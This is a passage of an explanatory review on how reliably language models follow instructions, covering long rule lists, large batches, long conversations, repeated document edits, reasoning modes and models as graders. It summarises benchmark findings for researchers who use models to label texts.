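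Compliance also depended on whether the rules were in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, or in the user's message. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message raised the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 followed by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's share by 8.7. The move had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 5. Researchers therefore have to test format and placement on the model they are using, though no format or placement made models follow the longest lists reliably.

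### Measuring capacity with meaningless text

When several rules govern one text, each rule narrows what the model can write. A score may therefore fall because the model has lost track of the rules or because the task has become harder. Kutomanov designed a test to separate these two causes, in which following one rule never makes it harder to follow another.

Each rule replaces one word with another, such as "lake" with "stone". A program builds the text by arranging words from a list of 2,220 short nouns in random order, so the text has no meaning to understand or preserve. In one small example, the text has 20 words, and "james" and "reign" each occur five times. The rules are to replace "james" with "hang" and "reign" with "steal", so a line that begins "reign cab reign luck" should come back beginning "steal cab steal luck".

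The measurement then proceeds as follows:

1. The program works out the correct text and compares the model's answer with it line by line.
2. Every place where a word should change counts as one trial, with the result right or wrong. The small example yields ten trials.
3. A statistical model estimates how the odds of a right replacement depend on the number of rules, the rule's position in the list, the length of the text, the position of the word and the share of words that need replacing. It also allows for some tasks being harder than others.
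4. With the other kinds of load set to their lowest, Kutomanov adds up the cost of each further rule until the estimated share of right replacements falls to 95%. The number of rules at that point is the instruction capacity.

GPT-4o mini had a capacity of about 37 to 38 rules, or about 18 to 19 when every word in the text needed replacing, based on 642,430 trials from 2,958 requests. It is a small model from July 2024 and the only one measured so far, so these figures don't show what current models can do.

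The 95% is for a single replacement. If a text used each of 37 rules once and failures were independent, the whole text would be right only about 15% of the time. The main figure is also somewhat idealised, because it assumes a short text and very rare replacements, but 37 rules with rare replacements need a long text.

The effect of frequency is probably the most useful result for people who write codebooks. With eight rules, GPT-4o mini made about half of the replacements correctly when the text contained only the eight target words. The model made nearly all of them correctly when the text contained 64 different words, although that text was longer. Rules that seldom apply may therefore be easier for a model to follow than their number suggests. But replacing words takes no judgement, and nobody has shown the same for rules that require interpretation.

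### Where a rule stands in the list

Kutomanov shuffled the rules, which separates the effect of a rule's position from the difficulty of its words. GPT-4o mini applied the first eight rules in a list about equally well. For rules 65 to 128, the odds of a correct replacement were about a third of those for the first rule. If the model applied the first rule correctly 95% of the time, it would apply each of these later rules correctly about 87% of the time.

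IFScale shows a similar bias, though mainly in mid-length lists. Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate in the last third of each list by the error rate in the first third. The ratio was close to 1 in short lists and highest at around 150 to 200 words. With more than 300 words, it fell to between 1 and 1.5 for most models because they missed words throughout the list. In Vasileva's lists of up to 12 rules, position made almost no difference.

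*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found clear effects of the order and number of rules, even in short lists. Its benchmark, MOSAIC, uses rules that a company might set, such as keeping paragraphs short or avoiding unsupported superlatives. Seven models, all small or since superseded, wrote marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts under 1 to 20 of these rules. Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed rules near the start of the list more reliably, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mixtral did better with those near the end. Nearly all the models did worse with more than 15 rules.

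The preference for early rules may be partly an artefact of the scoring. Purpura and colleagues calculated the score for the first position from all prompts, but the score for the 19th only from prompts with 19 or 20 rules. A model that does worse with long lists will appear to follow late rules less well even if position has no effect. This cannot explain why Claude and Gemini did better with late rules, so that result is more convincing. However, their scores rose sharply at the 19th position and dropped at the 20th, where there were few prompts to measure.

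Putting the most important rule first suits some models but not others. Order can also matter in labelling. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in a codebook, small models changed about a fifth of their labels. A researcher with a long codebook can test an important rule at the beginning, middle and end, and compare the model's labels with human labels each time.

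## Large batches, long conversations and repeated edits

A researcher may paste 2,000 survey responses into one request, and an editor may ask a model for 20 changes to the same report. Models can fail at these tasks even when each response or change is easy on its own. In studies from 2026, models that had labelled single items almost perfectly rarely gave a correct total for 1,000 of them, and three of the best models lost about a quarter of a document's content over 20 editing steps.

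### Many texts in one request

*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested how many easy items a model can process at once. Each of its eight tasks ended in a total, such as the number of positive film reviews in a batch, the number of news articles in each category, or the sum of the answers to arithmetic problems. The 16 models included GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all since superseded.

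The researchers first gave the models each item alone and kept only the items that every model got right. This removed difficult and ambiguous texts, so later failures had to come from handling many items together. They then put between 2 and 2,000 items in one request, with five random samples for each batch size. (News articles are longer, so those batches stopped at 200.)

With fewer than 50 items, the average success rate was above 60% on every task except arithmetic. All the models did noticeably worse above 200 items. At 1,000 or more, no model gave the right total more than 40% of the time, and at 2,000 they all fell below 20%. Averaged over all batch sizes, GPT-5 did best with 81.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst with 37.7%.

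These figures make the labels look worse than they were, because an answer counted as correct only if the total was exactly right. A model that labelled each item correctly 99.9% of the time, which would satisfy a researcher, would get every label right in 82% of batches of 200 items but in only 14% of batches of 2,000.

Chen and colleagues also ran a version in which 12 of the cheaper models had to list a label for every item before giving the total. This shows how many labels were wrong:

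| Model | Requests with at least one wrong label | Average number of wrong labels in those requests |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 8.2% | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.4% | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 22.4% | 117.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 35.6% | 53.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer labelling mistakes than its poor totals would suggest, so it was probably bad at counting. Grok 4 Fast failed less often than Llama 3.3, but when it failed, it usually got a great many labels wrong. MiniMax M2.5 looks better here than it should because it often gave answers the program could not read.

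The limit on answer length may have caused some of the failures in the largest batches. Each model could write at most 20,000 tokens, or about ten per item in a batch of 2,000.

#### Number of items or length of text

A bigger batch also makes the prompt longer, and earlier research had found that models do worse with long prompts. To separate the effect of length from that of the number of items, Chen and colleagues added meaningless sentences such as "The grass is green" to every item. The average item grew from about 136 to 326 tokens, but success rates for a given number of items stayed much the same. It made little difference whether the extra sentences came before, after or in the middle of the real text.

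Those sentences were labelled as irrelevant, which made them easy to ignore. A second test, which avoids this problem, used some batches built from the longest items in each dataset and others built from the shortest. Across all batches, success had a correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with the length of the prompt. Among batches with the same number of items, the correlation with length was close to zero. The number of separate judgements therefore seems to matter more than the amount of text, at least for prompts of moderate length. The study did not cover extremely long ones.

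#### Choosing a batch size

Giving the model one text per request avoids these problems, but every request must then include the codebook. With a 3,000-word codebook and 1,000 speeches of 200 words each, one speech per request means sending 3.2 million words. Batches of ten bring most of the possible saving, reducing the total to 500,000 words, compared with 215,000 for batches of 200.

This study's items were easy and needed no codebook, so its results don't show what batch size is safe with a real one. A researcher can find a safe size by labelling a few hundred texts both one at a time and in batches, then comparing the labels. It also helps to ask for a numbered label for each text and count the labels with a program, since the models often got totals wrong even when they had listed every label correctly.

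The program should also check that no labels are missing. In 171 of 4,620 requests, nearly all with 500 items or more, the model labelled only the first part of the batch. It suggested using smaller batches in 27 of those cases. If the texts were in date order, the missing labels would all be for the most recent ones, and the gap could look like a change over time. Shuffling the texts before dividing them into batches prevents this.

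### Instructions from earlier in a conversation

People who use a chatbot often give their instructions once and expect the model to keep following them. *Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,501 three-turn conversations in eight languages, based on IFEval. The second and third turns each added a requirement, and the earlier ones stayed in force. All 14 models did worse with each turn. The average accuracy of o1-preview, a leading model at the time, fell from 0.877 on the first turn to 0.707 on the third.

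The extra requirements would have lowered the scores even in a single prompt. But as Kutomanov notes in a review of this research, the models also increasingly broke requirements they had met earlier in the same conversation.

*MMMT-IF* (2024) used longer conversations about images, with up to 20 turns and six requirements. The average share of requirements that three models met fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the last. People answering the same questions met 94%. According to Kutomanov, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the models' share by 22 percentage points. So the models could often meet the requirements but failed to find them in earlier messages.

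#### Fifty turns

All of those models are long out of date. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test on 11 more recent models. Ten were open, and the other, a cheap Google model called Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, did best overall. None of the 11 was among the strongest models of 2026.

The test has 1,400 conversations of 50 turns. In each, a simulated user with a particular job and interests asks questions that might come up during a day. The constraints come from real conversations with chatbots, and include writing without pronouns and keeping every answer snarky. Canaverde and colleagues left out constraints that models usually meet without being told, and those that three judge models often disagreed on. An answer counted as correct only if it met every constraint in force at that point.

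| Constraints in the conversation | Average fall in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50 | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, with two more added later | 63% | 40% |
| Up to three at a time, added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

(The paper's abstract gives a fall of more than 11% for a single constraint, which seems to be the smallest among the models.)

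The 63% is partly a result of comparing a first turn that had one constraint with a last turn that had three. But adding constraints gradually also reduced accuracy, which was lower after the third was added than in conversations that started with all three.

Replacing an old constraint with a new one, even late in the conversation, brought accuracy back to about its first-turn level, but accuracy then fell faster than before. A model can therefore still follow a new instruction late in a long conversation, but it follows that instruction less reliably over the next turns.

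Some of the decline may have occurred because the models could no longer see the original constraint. When a conversation became too long for a model to take in, the test dropped the oldest messages, possibly including the one that contained the constraint. This cannot explain the 27% fall in the last row, because every constraint in force there was at most 15 turns old.

The judge model, gpt-oss-120b, was also strict. In a check on answers written to meet or break a constraint, it wrongly failed 11.5% of those that met it and wrongly passed 0.7% of those that broke it. This probably makes the scores a little low, but an error that affects all turns equally should not produce a decline from the first turn to the last.

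A researcher who pastes a codebook into a chat and then sends speeches one at a time is having this kind of conversation. SEQUOR's constraints cover style and format, and we don't know whether models also follow category definitions less reliably as a conversation goes on. Starting a new conversation with the full codebook for each text or small batch easily avoids the risk. If editing a draft requires one continuous conversation, it makes sense to repeat the important instructions in the latest message.

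### Repeated edits to one document

A model may correct interview transcripts, remove names and split the text into excerpts before anyone labels them. If it drops or alters an answer, even a perfect coder will label the wrong text. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much damage builds up when a model edits the same document many times.

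Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of files from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, fiction, crystallography and music notation. The main documents are real ones from the internet, mostly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long. Each set also contains related files that the model does not need, as work folders usually do.

#### Measuring damage without a correct answer

Checking an edit normally requires a correct version to compare it with, and preparing thousands of those would be very expensive. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using edits that can be undone. In one example, the model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merges them back into one file in order of date. If it does both steps properly, the result has the same content as the original ledger. The full procedure has four steps:

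1. The model receives the files and an instruction to change them.
2. In a new session, it receives the changed files and an instruction to reverse the change.
3. A program compares the result with the original and gives it a score from 0 to 100.
4. The next pair of edits starts from that result, including any damage.

Ten of these round trips make 20 editing steps.

The researchers wrote a separate comparison program for each field so that the score would reflect content rather than wording. The recipe program extracts the ingredients, the steps and the tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms does not affect the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers it. A score of 75 therefore means a substantial loss of content, but it does not mean that a quarter of the words are wrong.

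Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. These six show the range:

| Model | After 2 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three models lost 25% on average, and the average across all 19 was about 50%. A short test would not have predicted the final ranking. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 were almost level after two steps but 16 points apart after 20.

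Results also depended heavily on the field. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 steps. Seventeen of the 19 models met this threshold for Python code, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met it in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did worse with ordinary prose than with code. Edits that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting it or sorting its contents into categories, were harder than local changes.

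#### How small losses compound

GPT-5.4's final score of 71.5 corresponds to losing about 1.7% of the remaining content at each of the 20 steps (0.983²⁰ ≈ 0.71). Someone checking a single step might well miss a loss of that size. To finish with 98%, a model would have to keep 99.9% at each step.

Losses were larger in the early round trips than in the later ones. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% after the first round trip, and ten round trips at that rate would have left 56%. One reason for the slowdown is that most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so later round trips repeated earlier ones. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 finished with 87% when it repeated one pair of edits ten times and with 67% when the edits varied. Real work is usually varied, so the main results may be too favourable in this respect. The damage continued beyond 20 steps, and after 100 steps GPT-5.4 was down to 58.7%.

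The smooth averages also hide sudden losses in individual documents. At least 80% of each model's total loss came from round trips that lowered the score by 10 points or more. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had at least one such drop, as did 50% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 55% of GPT-5.4's. Many documents therefore came through with little damage, while others lost a large part of their content in a single round trip. Someone who checks only every fifth edit could easily miss the one that caused the damage.

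Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a reader may notice because the document gets shorter. In the strongest models, more of the damage came from altering content, such as changing a number, which leaves the document about the same length.

#### What made the damage worse

Longer documents degraded more. After 20 steps, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of about 10,000. Removing the unneeded files raised its score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8. Someone preparing texts for analysis can therefore give the model short sections and leave out unneeded files.

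All four GPT models that Laban and colleagues tested did slightly worse when given tools to search and replace text or run code. Their scores fell by 6 points on average, and GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. Such tools let a model edit a document without writing it all out again, but the models still wrote out many files themselves, and using the tools meant that they had to read two to five times as much text.

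#### How far the results apply

A round trip shows whether content survived, but not whether the model did the edit well. A ledger that was only partly split is easier to put back together. GPT-5.4 reviewed a sample of about 12,400 steps and judged that the model had attempted at least part of the instruction in 94% of them, but only part of it in 17%. The scores may therefore be somewhat too high. The method also cannot test edits with no exact reverse, such as shortening a report or improving its style.

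However, few people would make 20 major changes to a document without looking at it. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which the researchers published after the paper attracted attention, describes the benchmark as a stress test of work with little human checking. It says the benchmark does not measure how useful AI systems are or how satisfied their users would be. It gives the loss for strong models as roughly 19% to 34%, which matches the five best models in the paper, and as less than 1% for Python.

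They also say that their tools were simple, and that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification, human oversight and software built for a particular field. That is plausible, but the note gives no figures for how much these measures help. The paper's results give better reason for optimism about the models. GPT-4o scored 14.7, and GPT-5.4, tested in a version released 16 months later, scored 71.5. Newer models have since replaced both, so 25% is probably too high for today's best models.

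Tests of more elaborate editing systems suggest that the problem persists. In *DocOps* (2026), AI agents working on office files often made changes that looked right locally but lost track of the document as a whole. Some agents left pages in the wrong place, and others broke formulas or heading levels while making the requested edit. *WordEval* (2026) covers eight systems that edit Microsoft Word documents, and even the best one scored lower on tasks that combined several edits than on tasks that needed only one. Both benchmarks measure success in a single task, so their scores cannot be compared with the losses in DELEGATE-52.

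Another approach is to stop bad edits before they reach the file. *RevGuard* (2026) checks each proposed change against a written contract that sets out what the model may alter, and checks that nobody else has changed the files in the meantime. A contract can protect the parts of a document that should stay the same, but an error in a part the model may alter could still get through.

Researchers can apply the same idea with ordinary software. If the task is to remove names from interviews, a program can list every difference between the old and new versions, and a person can look for changes unrelated to names. Asking a model whether the two versions mean the same thing is less reliable. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate pairs of documents of similar length, its ratings correlated at only 0.47 with the scores from their comparison programs, and it tended to miss serious errors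 in documents that looked much like the original.

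## How reasoning and task difficulty affect instruction following

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This helps them with mathematics and computer code, but when researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, reasoning fixed some instruction-following failures and caused others. Models also tend to break more constraints when a prompt adds harder work, and to solve fewer problems when it adds constraints.

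### Writing out reasoning before an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and its input for each token includes everything it has written so far. It can therefore write down intermediate steps and use them to reach its answer. Users can prompt it to do this with a line such as "think step by step", which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Developers have also trained reasoning models, which do this at length by default and use special markers to separate the reasoning from the answer.

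Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a letter in exactly three paragraphs, without commas. A model that reasons first can list both constraints, plan the paragraphs and check a draft. But it may also write 500 words about what the letter means, which puts more distance between the constraints and the answer.

### Losses with step-by-step prompts

To find out which effect is stronger, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, ran 15 models with and without a step-by-step prompt. They used IFEval and ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions whose constraints can depend on one another. If an answer fails a constraint in ComplexBench, it also fails any that depend on it. The table gives the percentage of constraints that five of the models met:

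| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, step by step | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |

With the step-by-step prompt, every model did worse on ComplexBench, and only Mixtral did better on IFEval. All these models are now out of date.

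The losses were much smaller for models with built-in reasoning. With thinking mode on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 0.4 points on IFEval (about three constraints in the whole test) and 0.8 on ComplexBench. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 1.9 points below DeepSeek-V3 on IFEval and 0.1 below on ComplexBench, though the two also differ in their training. The study is therefore good evidence that a step-by-step prompt could harm older models, but it only weakly suggests that built-in reasoning harms instruction following.

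#### Patterns in the answers

Li and colleagues read more than 1,500 cases by hand and found that reasoning often helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with unusual demands on words, such as using the letter "q" six times. Reasoning hurt when the model planned the content but missed a simple rule, such as a word limit, or when it added something seemingly helpful that broke a constraint, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

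These patterns are too inconsistent to predict what will happen with a new prompt. For example, repeating the user's request before answering appears among both the successes and the failures.

#### Attention to the constraints

When a model calculates the next token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to 1. Li and colleagues identified the tokens in each prompt that stated a constraint and calculated

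constraint attention = total weight on the constraint tokens / number of constraint tokens

They averaged constraint attention over the model's layers to track it through each response. In the answers alone, excluding the reasoning, it was usually lower when the model had reasoned first. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the small model for which they report the comparison, the average drop was larger when reasoning had made the answer worse.

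Some of the drop in attention occurs simply because reasoning adds tokens. Adding 600 tokens of reasoning to 200 tokens of other text lowers the average attention weight per token from 1/200 to 1/800, even if the constraints are just as prominent relative to everything else. The difference in attention between better and worse answers is more informative, because reasoning length had little relation to success. But this correlation does not prove that low attention caused the failures.

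#### Remedies

One of the four remedies the researchers tried, putting corrected examples in the prompt, made all the Llama models much worse on IFEval. Another, asking a model to review and revise its own answer, raised DeepSeek-V3 from 84.3 to 88.3 on IFEval, above its score without reasoning, but made most models worse on ComplexBench. A third, letting the model decide whether to reason, improved every score on ComplexBench, though the models often chose to reason when it did not help.

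The most consistent gains came from a separate classifier, trained for each model, that predicted whether reasoning would help with a particular prompt. However, these gains are relative to step-by-step prompting. For 10 of the 13 models with detailed IFEval results, answering directly every time scored higher than using the classifier. (The classifier's scores come from only half of the prompts, so small differences mean little.)

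### Reasoning on and off in the same model

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, made a cleaner comparison by giving the same models the same requests with their built-in reasoning switched on and off. On IFEval, five Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters had pass rates 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points lower with reasoning on. Of four Hunyuan models, three had pass rates 1.5 to 3.3 points higher with reasoning on, and one did not change.

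These small averages hide larger changes in individual answers. Between 10% and 24% of prompts changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass, depending on the model. Some of those would probably have changed after any small alteration to the prompt, but the direction depended on the kind of constraint:

| Constraint | Change with reasoning, Qwen3 (points) | Change with reasoning, Hunyuan (points) |
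|---|---|---|
| Counting or coordination across the whole answer | +5.3 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
| Exact form, where one stray character can cause failure | −8.5 | −5.3 to −9.6 |
| Other | +0.6 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the Hunyuan results are the real test of the grouping. All four Hunyuan models showed the same pattern. The pattern also seems to fit the examples that Li and colleagues collected, where using six "q"s requires counting and a single comma breaks a ban on commas.

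Much of the loss on exact form occurred when the answer's length changed. A longer answer has more places where a forbidden comma, for example, could appear. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the loss was about 2 points, compared with 8.5 across all pairs, but the similar-length pairs leave out the cases in which reasoning changed the length most.

Senthil Kumar also scored how closely the reasoning text matched each constraint. For constraints on counting and coordination, this score had almost no correlation with success (0.02). A model can write about a rule in its reasoning and then break it in its answer, so reading the reasoning can't replace checking the answer.

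### Instructions about the reasoning itself

A user may also want to control the reasoning, for instance to keep it short or in French. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow such instructions, using 300 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, each with one instruction about how to reason. For comparison, they also had the models follow the same instructions when writing an explanation in the visible response.

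Six open reasoning models followed instructions 15.6% of the time on average when the instructions applied to their reasoning, and 57.3% when they applied to the visible response. The best model, Qwen3-235B, scored 25.0% and 78.7%. No model reasoned in JSON or entirely in capital letters when told to. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language. The lowest-scoring model did so about 27% of the time, which a model could achieve by always reasoning in English, because 14 of the 52 language instructions asked for English.

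A model that often breaks instructions in its reasoning may still follow them in its final answer. It can reason in plain English and then return perfect JSON, and most users need only the JSON. The reasoning matters more to users who pay for its length or read it to see how the model chose a label. If a codebook requires the coder to consider each exclusion in turn, a researcher who wants a record of those steps should ask for them in the visible response.

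Models' reasoning also followed instructions less often on harder questions. Across the five sources of questions, compliance and accuracy had an average correlation of 0.78, though this rests on only five data points per model. Kwon and colleagues suggest that training is partly responsible, because developers reward correct answers and pay little attention to the reasoning. When the researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on reasoning that did follow instructions, its compliance rose from 11% to 27% and its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. Longer training raised compliance to 44% but lowered accuracy to 68%.

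### Newer reasoning models in workplace tasks

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, see a "fundamental tension" in how developers currently train reasoning models. Any such tension has not stopped reasoning models from leading instruction-following tests. For example, a reasoning version of Grok 4.20 led Ai2's IFBench list in May 2026.

A comparison from January 2026 used work that companies actually give to models. Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026), in *The Instruction Gap*, collected 600 workplace questions with passages containing relevant information. Each model answered in a role such as IT support agent, under detailed rules on tone, format and permitted subjects. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers and counted the violations. These are 7 of the 13 results:

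| Model | Reasoning | Violations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | On | 660 | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 731 | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | On | 756 | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 782 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | On | 1,061 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 1,094 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 1,202 | 81% |

Tripathi and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that reasoning significantly improves instruction following. Two models without reasoning had far fewer violations than DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 differs from the others in much more than its reasoning, so its lead could have other causes. The only direct comparison is between Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without reasoning, where reasoning reduced violations by 9%. Claude Sonnet 4's result is hard to trust because the model was also the judge.

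Even GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, averaged more than one violation per question. A company choosing a model for this kind of work would learn more from testing each model on the company's own rules than from knowing whether it is a reasoning model.

### Constraints alongside a harder task

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested whether extra work makes models break constraints. The study added another task to each of 90 IFEval prompts, such as a trivia question, one to five arithmetic problems or an article to summarise. The models were o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, all since superseded. They kept the constraint 86% to 89% of the time without the extra task, but only 67% to 72% of the time with five arithmetic problems.

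Compliance dropped most for constraints on how an answer should end, while models mostly still obeyed bans on commas or particular words. Mittal compares this to people forgetting something they meant to do later.

However, many of the failures seem to come from reasonable readings of an unclear prompt. In one case, the model had to write a rap song that ended with "Peace!" and nothing after it, then summarize a news article. It ended the song correctly and wrote the summary below it, which the program marked as a failure. In another, the model had to list exactly three names as bullet points, and it failed because it also used bullets to work through the added arithmetic problem. In most of the 187 failures that Mittal examined, the model had followed the constraint within the original task but not across the whole response.

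Compliance returned to between 90% and 100% with a different layout, which stated the constraint at the top under a heading in capitals and ended with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions. This layout also left out the original writing task, so it was clear what the constraint applied to. In a separate test that changed only the reminder, including it raised compliance by just 2 to 6 points on average. Stating whether a rule covers the whole answer or one part of it may help more than repeating the rule.

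### Constraints that make the task harder

Training a model on a checking program can lower the quality of its answers, but adding a constraint to the prompt can also do so without any further training. Mittal reports that a formatting constraint cut o4-mini's accuracy on arithmetic from 93% to 27%. The detailed results give a different picture:

| Model | One problem, no constraint | One problem with constraint | Three problems with constraint | Five problems with constraint |
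|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 93.3% | 85.9% | 26.7% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.8% | 84.4% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.4% | 83.3% | 64.4% | 61.1% |

The 93% is for one problem without a constraint, and the 27% is for three problems with a constraint. Mittal did not test three problems without a constraint, so it is unclear how much of the drop the constraint caused. On a single problem, the constraint lowered o4-mini's score by 7 points and the other two models' scores by 3 and 11 points.

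It is also odd that o4-mini did twice as well with five problems as with three. The scoring may have contributed to the low figure, because the program took the last number in the response as the answer and so would mark a correct solution wrong if any other number came after it.

#### Constraints taken from a correct answer

Some constraints make a problem harder, so a fall in accuracy is not always the model's fault. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), who also created AgentIF, tried to rule out this explanation in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. They kept only problems that a model had solved, then derived five constraints from its own correct answer. For example, if the solution had 120 words and used an equation, the new prompt might require both. The model then tried the problem again.

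Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of 21 models, still solved 97% of the mathematics problems, 93% of the programming tasks and 85% of the questions that required combining several facts. GPT-4.1 mini solved 94% of the mathematics problems but only 51% of the programming tasks.

Part of the loss comes from changing the prompt, even without adding constraints. For six models, Qi and colleagues also reworded the mathematics problems to make them as long as the versions with constraints. The models solved about 95% of the reworded problems and 89% of those with constraints, so rewording alone accounts for roughly half of the loss. The constraints were also more harmful than they seem, because writing a solution with 120 words on purpose is difficult, even though a solution may happen to have that length. Length and keyword constraints did the most damage on average, and constraints on structure did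 the least.

Some failed answers had the wrong solution, while others had the right solution but lacked a unit or used the wrong format. In the mathematics problems, attention to the constraints was higher in failed attempts than in successful ones, especially near the end. Li and colleagues found lower attention to the constraints in failures, but they defined failure as breaking a constraint rather than getting the solution wrong. Both results could be true if a model has to divide its attention between the constraints and the problem, though neither study tested this directly.

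#### Asking for a label and nothing else

Researchers who label texts often ask for the answer in a fixed format so that a program can read it. *The Format Tax* (2026) measured how this affects accuracy on tasks that require reasoning. Average accuracy was 61.5% when models answered freely and 57.3% when the prompt asked for a structured format. Software that forced the output into the format raised the share of valid answers from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell further, to 55.7%. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from the request for a format.

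The instruction "Answer with the label only" also keeps a model without built-in reasoning from working through the codebook before it answers. The researcher can instead let the model discuss the rules in ordinary prose and put the label on the last line, or extract the label with a second request. None of these studies tested a long codebook, so it makes sense to label a sample with and without the discussion and compare both sets of results with human labels.

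## Models as graders of other models' answers

Grading is a text judgement task in which the text is an answer to a request. A judge model, which grades other models' answers, can misinterpret its instructions like any other coder, and it may also have to grade its own answers. Strong judge models choose the better of two answers about as people do. They are worse at detecting when an answer breaks a constraint, and some still change their verdict when the order of the two answers is swapped.

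### Three formats

A judge model can score a single answer, compare two answers, or check one answer against a list of criteria. Scoring is cheap when there are many answers, since comparing ten answers with each other takes 45 comparisons, but a score may miss a small difference that a direct comparison would show. This invented prompt uses a list of criteria:

> Below are a tenant's question and an answer to it. For each criterion, write "yes" if the answer meets it and "no" if it does not.
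> 1. The answer says who has to pay for the repair.
> 2. A reader with no legal training could follow it.
> 3. It has fewer than 100 words.

Such a list is a short codebook. Prompts for the other two formats often contain much less detail. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked the judge to consider six qualities, including depth and creativity, without defining them or explaining how to weigh them.

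### Agreement with people in 2023

Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six models, and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better. On the first part of each question, GPT-4's choice matched a person's 85% of the time, compared with 81% between two people.

Those percentages leave out ties, including every case in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, while random choices would give 33%. GPT-4 therefore did about as well as a person by either count, but the 85% figure overstates how easy the task was. Agreement also ranged from about 70% when the models were similar in quality to nearly 100% when one was much better.

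The same study tested for three biases, with GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 as additional judges. All three judges are long out of date.

- **Position.** The researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave pairs of similar quality, and showed each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs and Claude-v1 for only 24%. Most of the changed verdicts favoured whichever answer came first.
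- **Length.** They took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.
- **Own answers.** GPT-4's answers won about 10% more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were. For Claude-v1 the difference was 25%. But the judges also favoured some other models, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to call this a bias.

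GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to mathematics problems in 14 of 20 trials, although it could solve at least some of those problems when asked separately. The wrong answers in the prompt apparently misled it. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and put its solution in the judging prompt, it failed in only 3 trials.

### Measuring position bias

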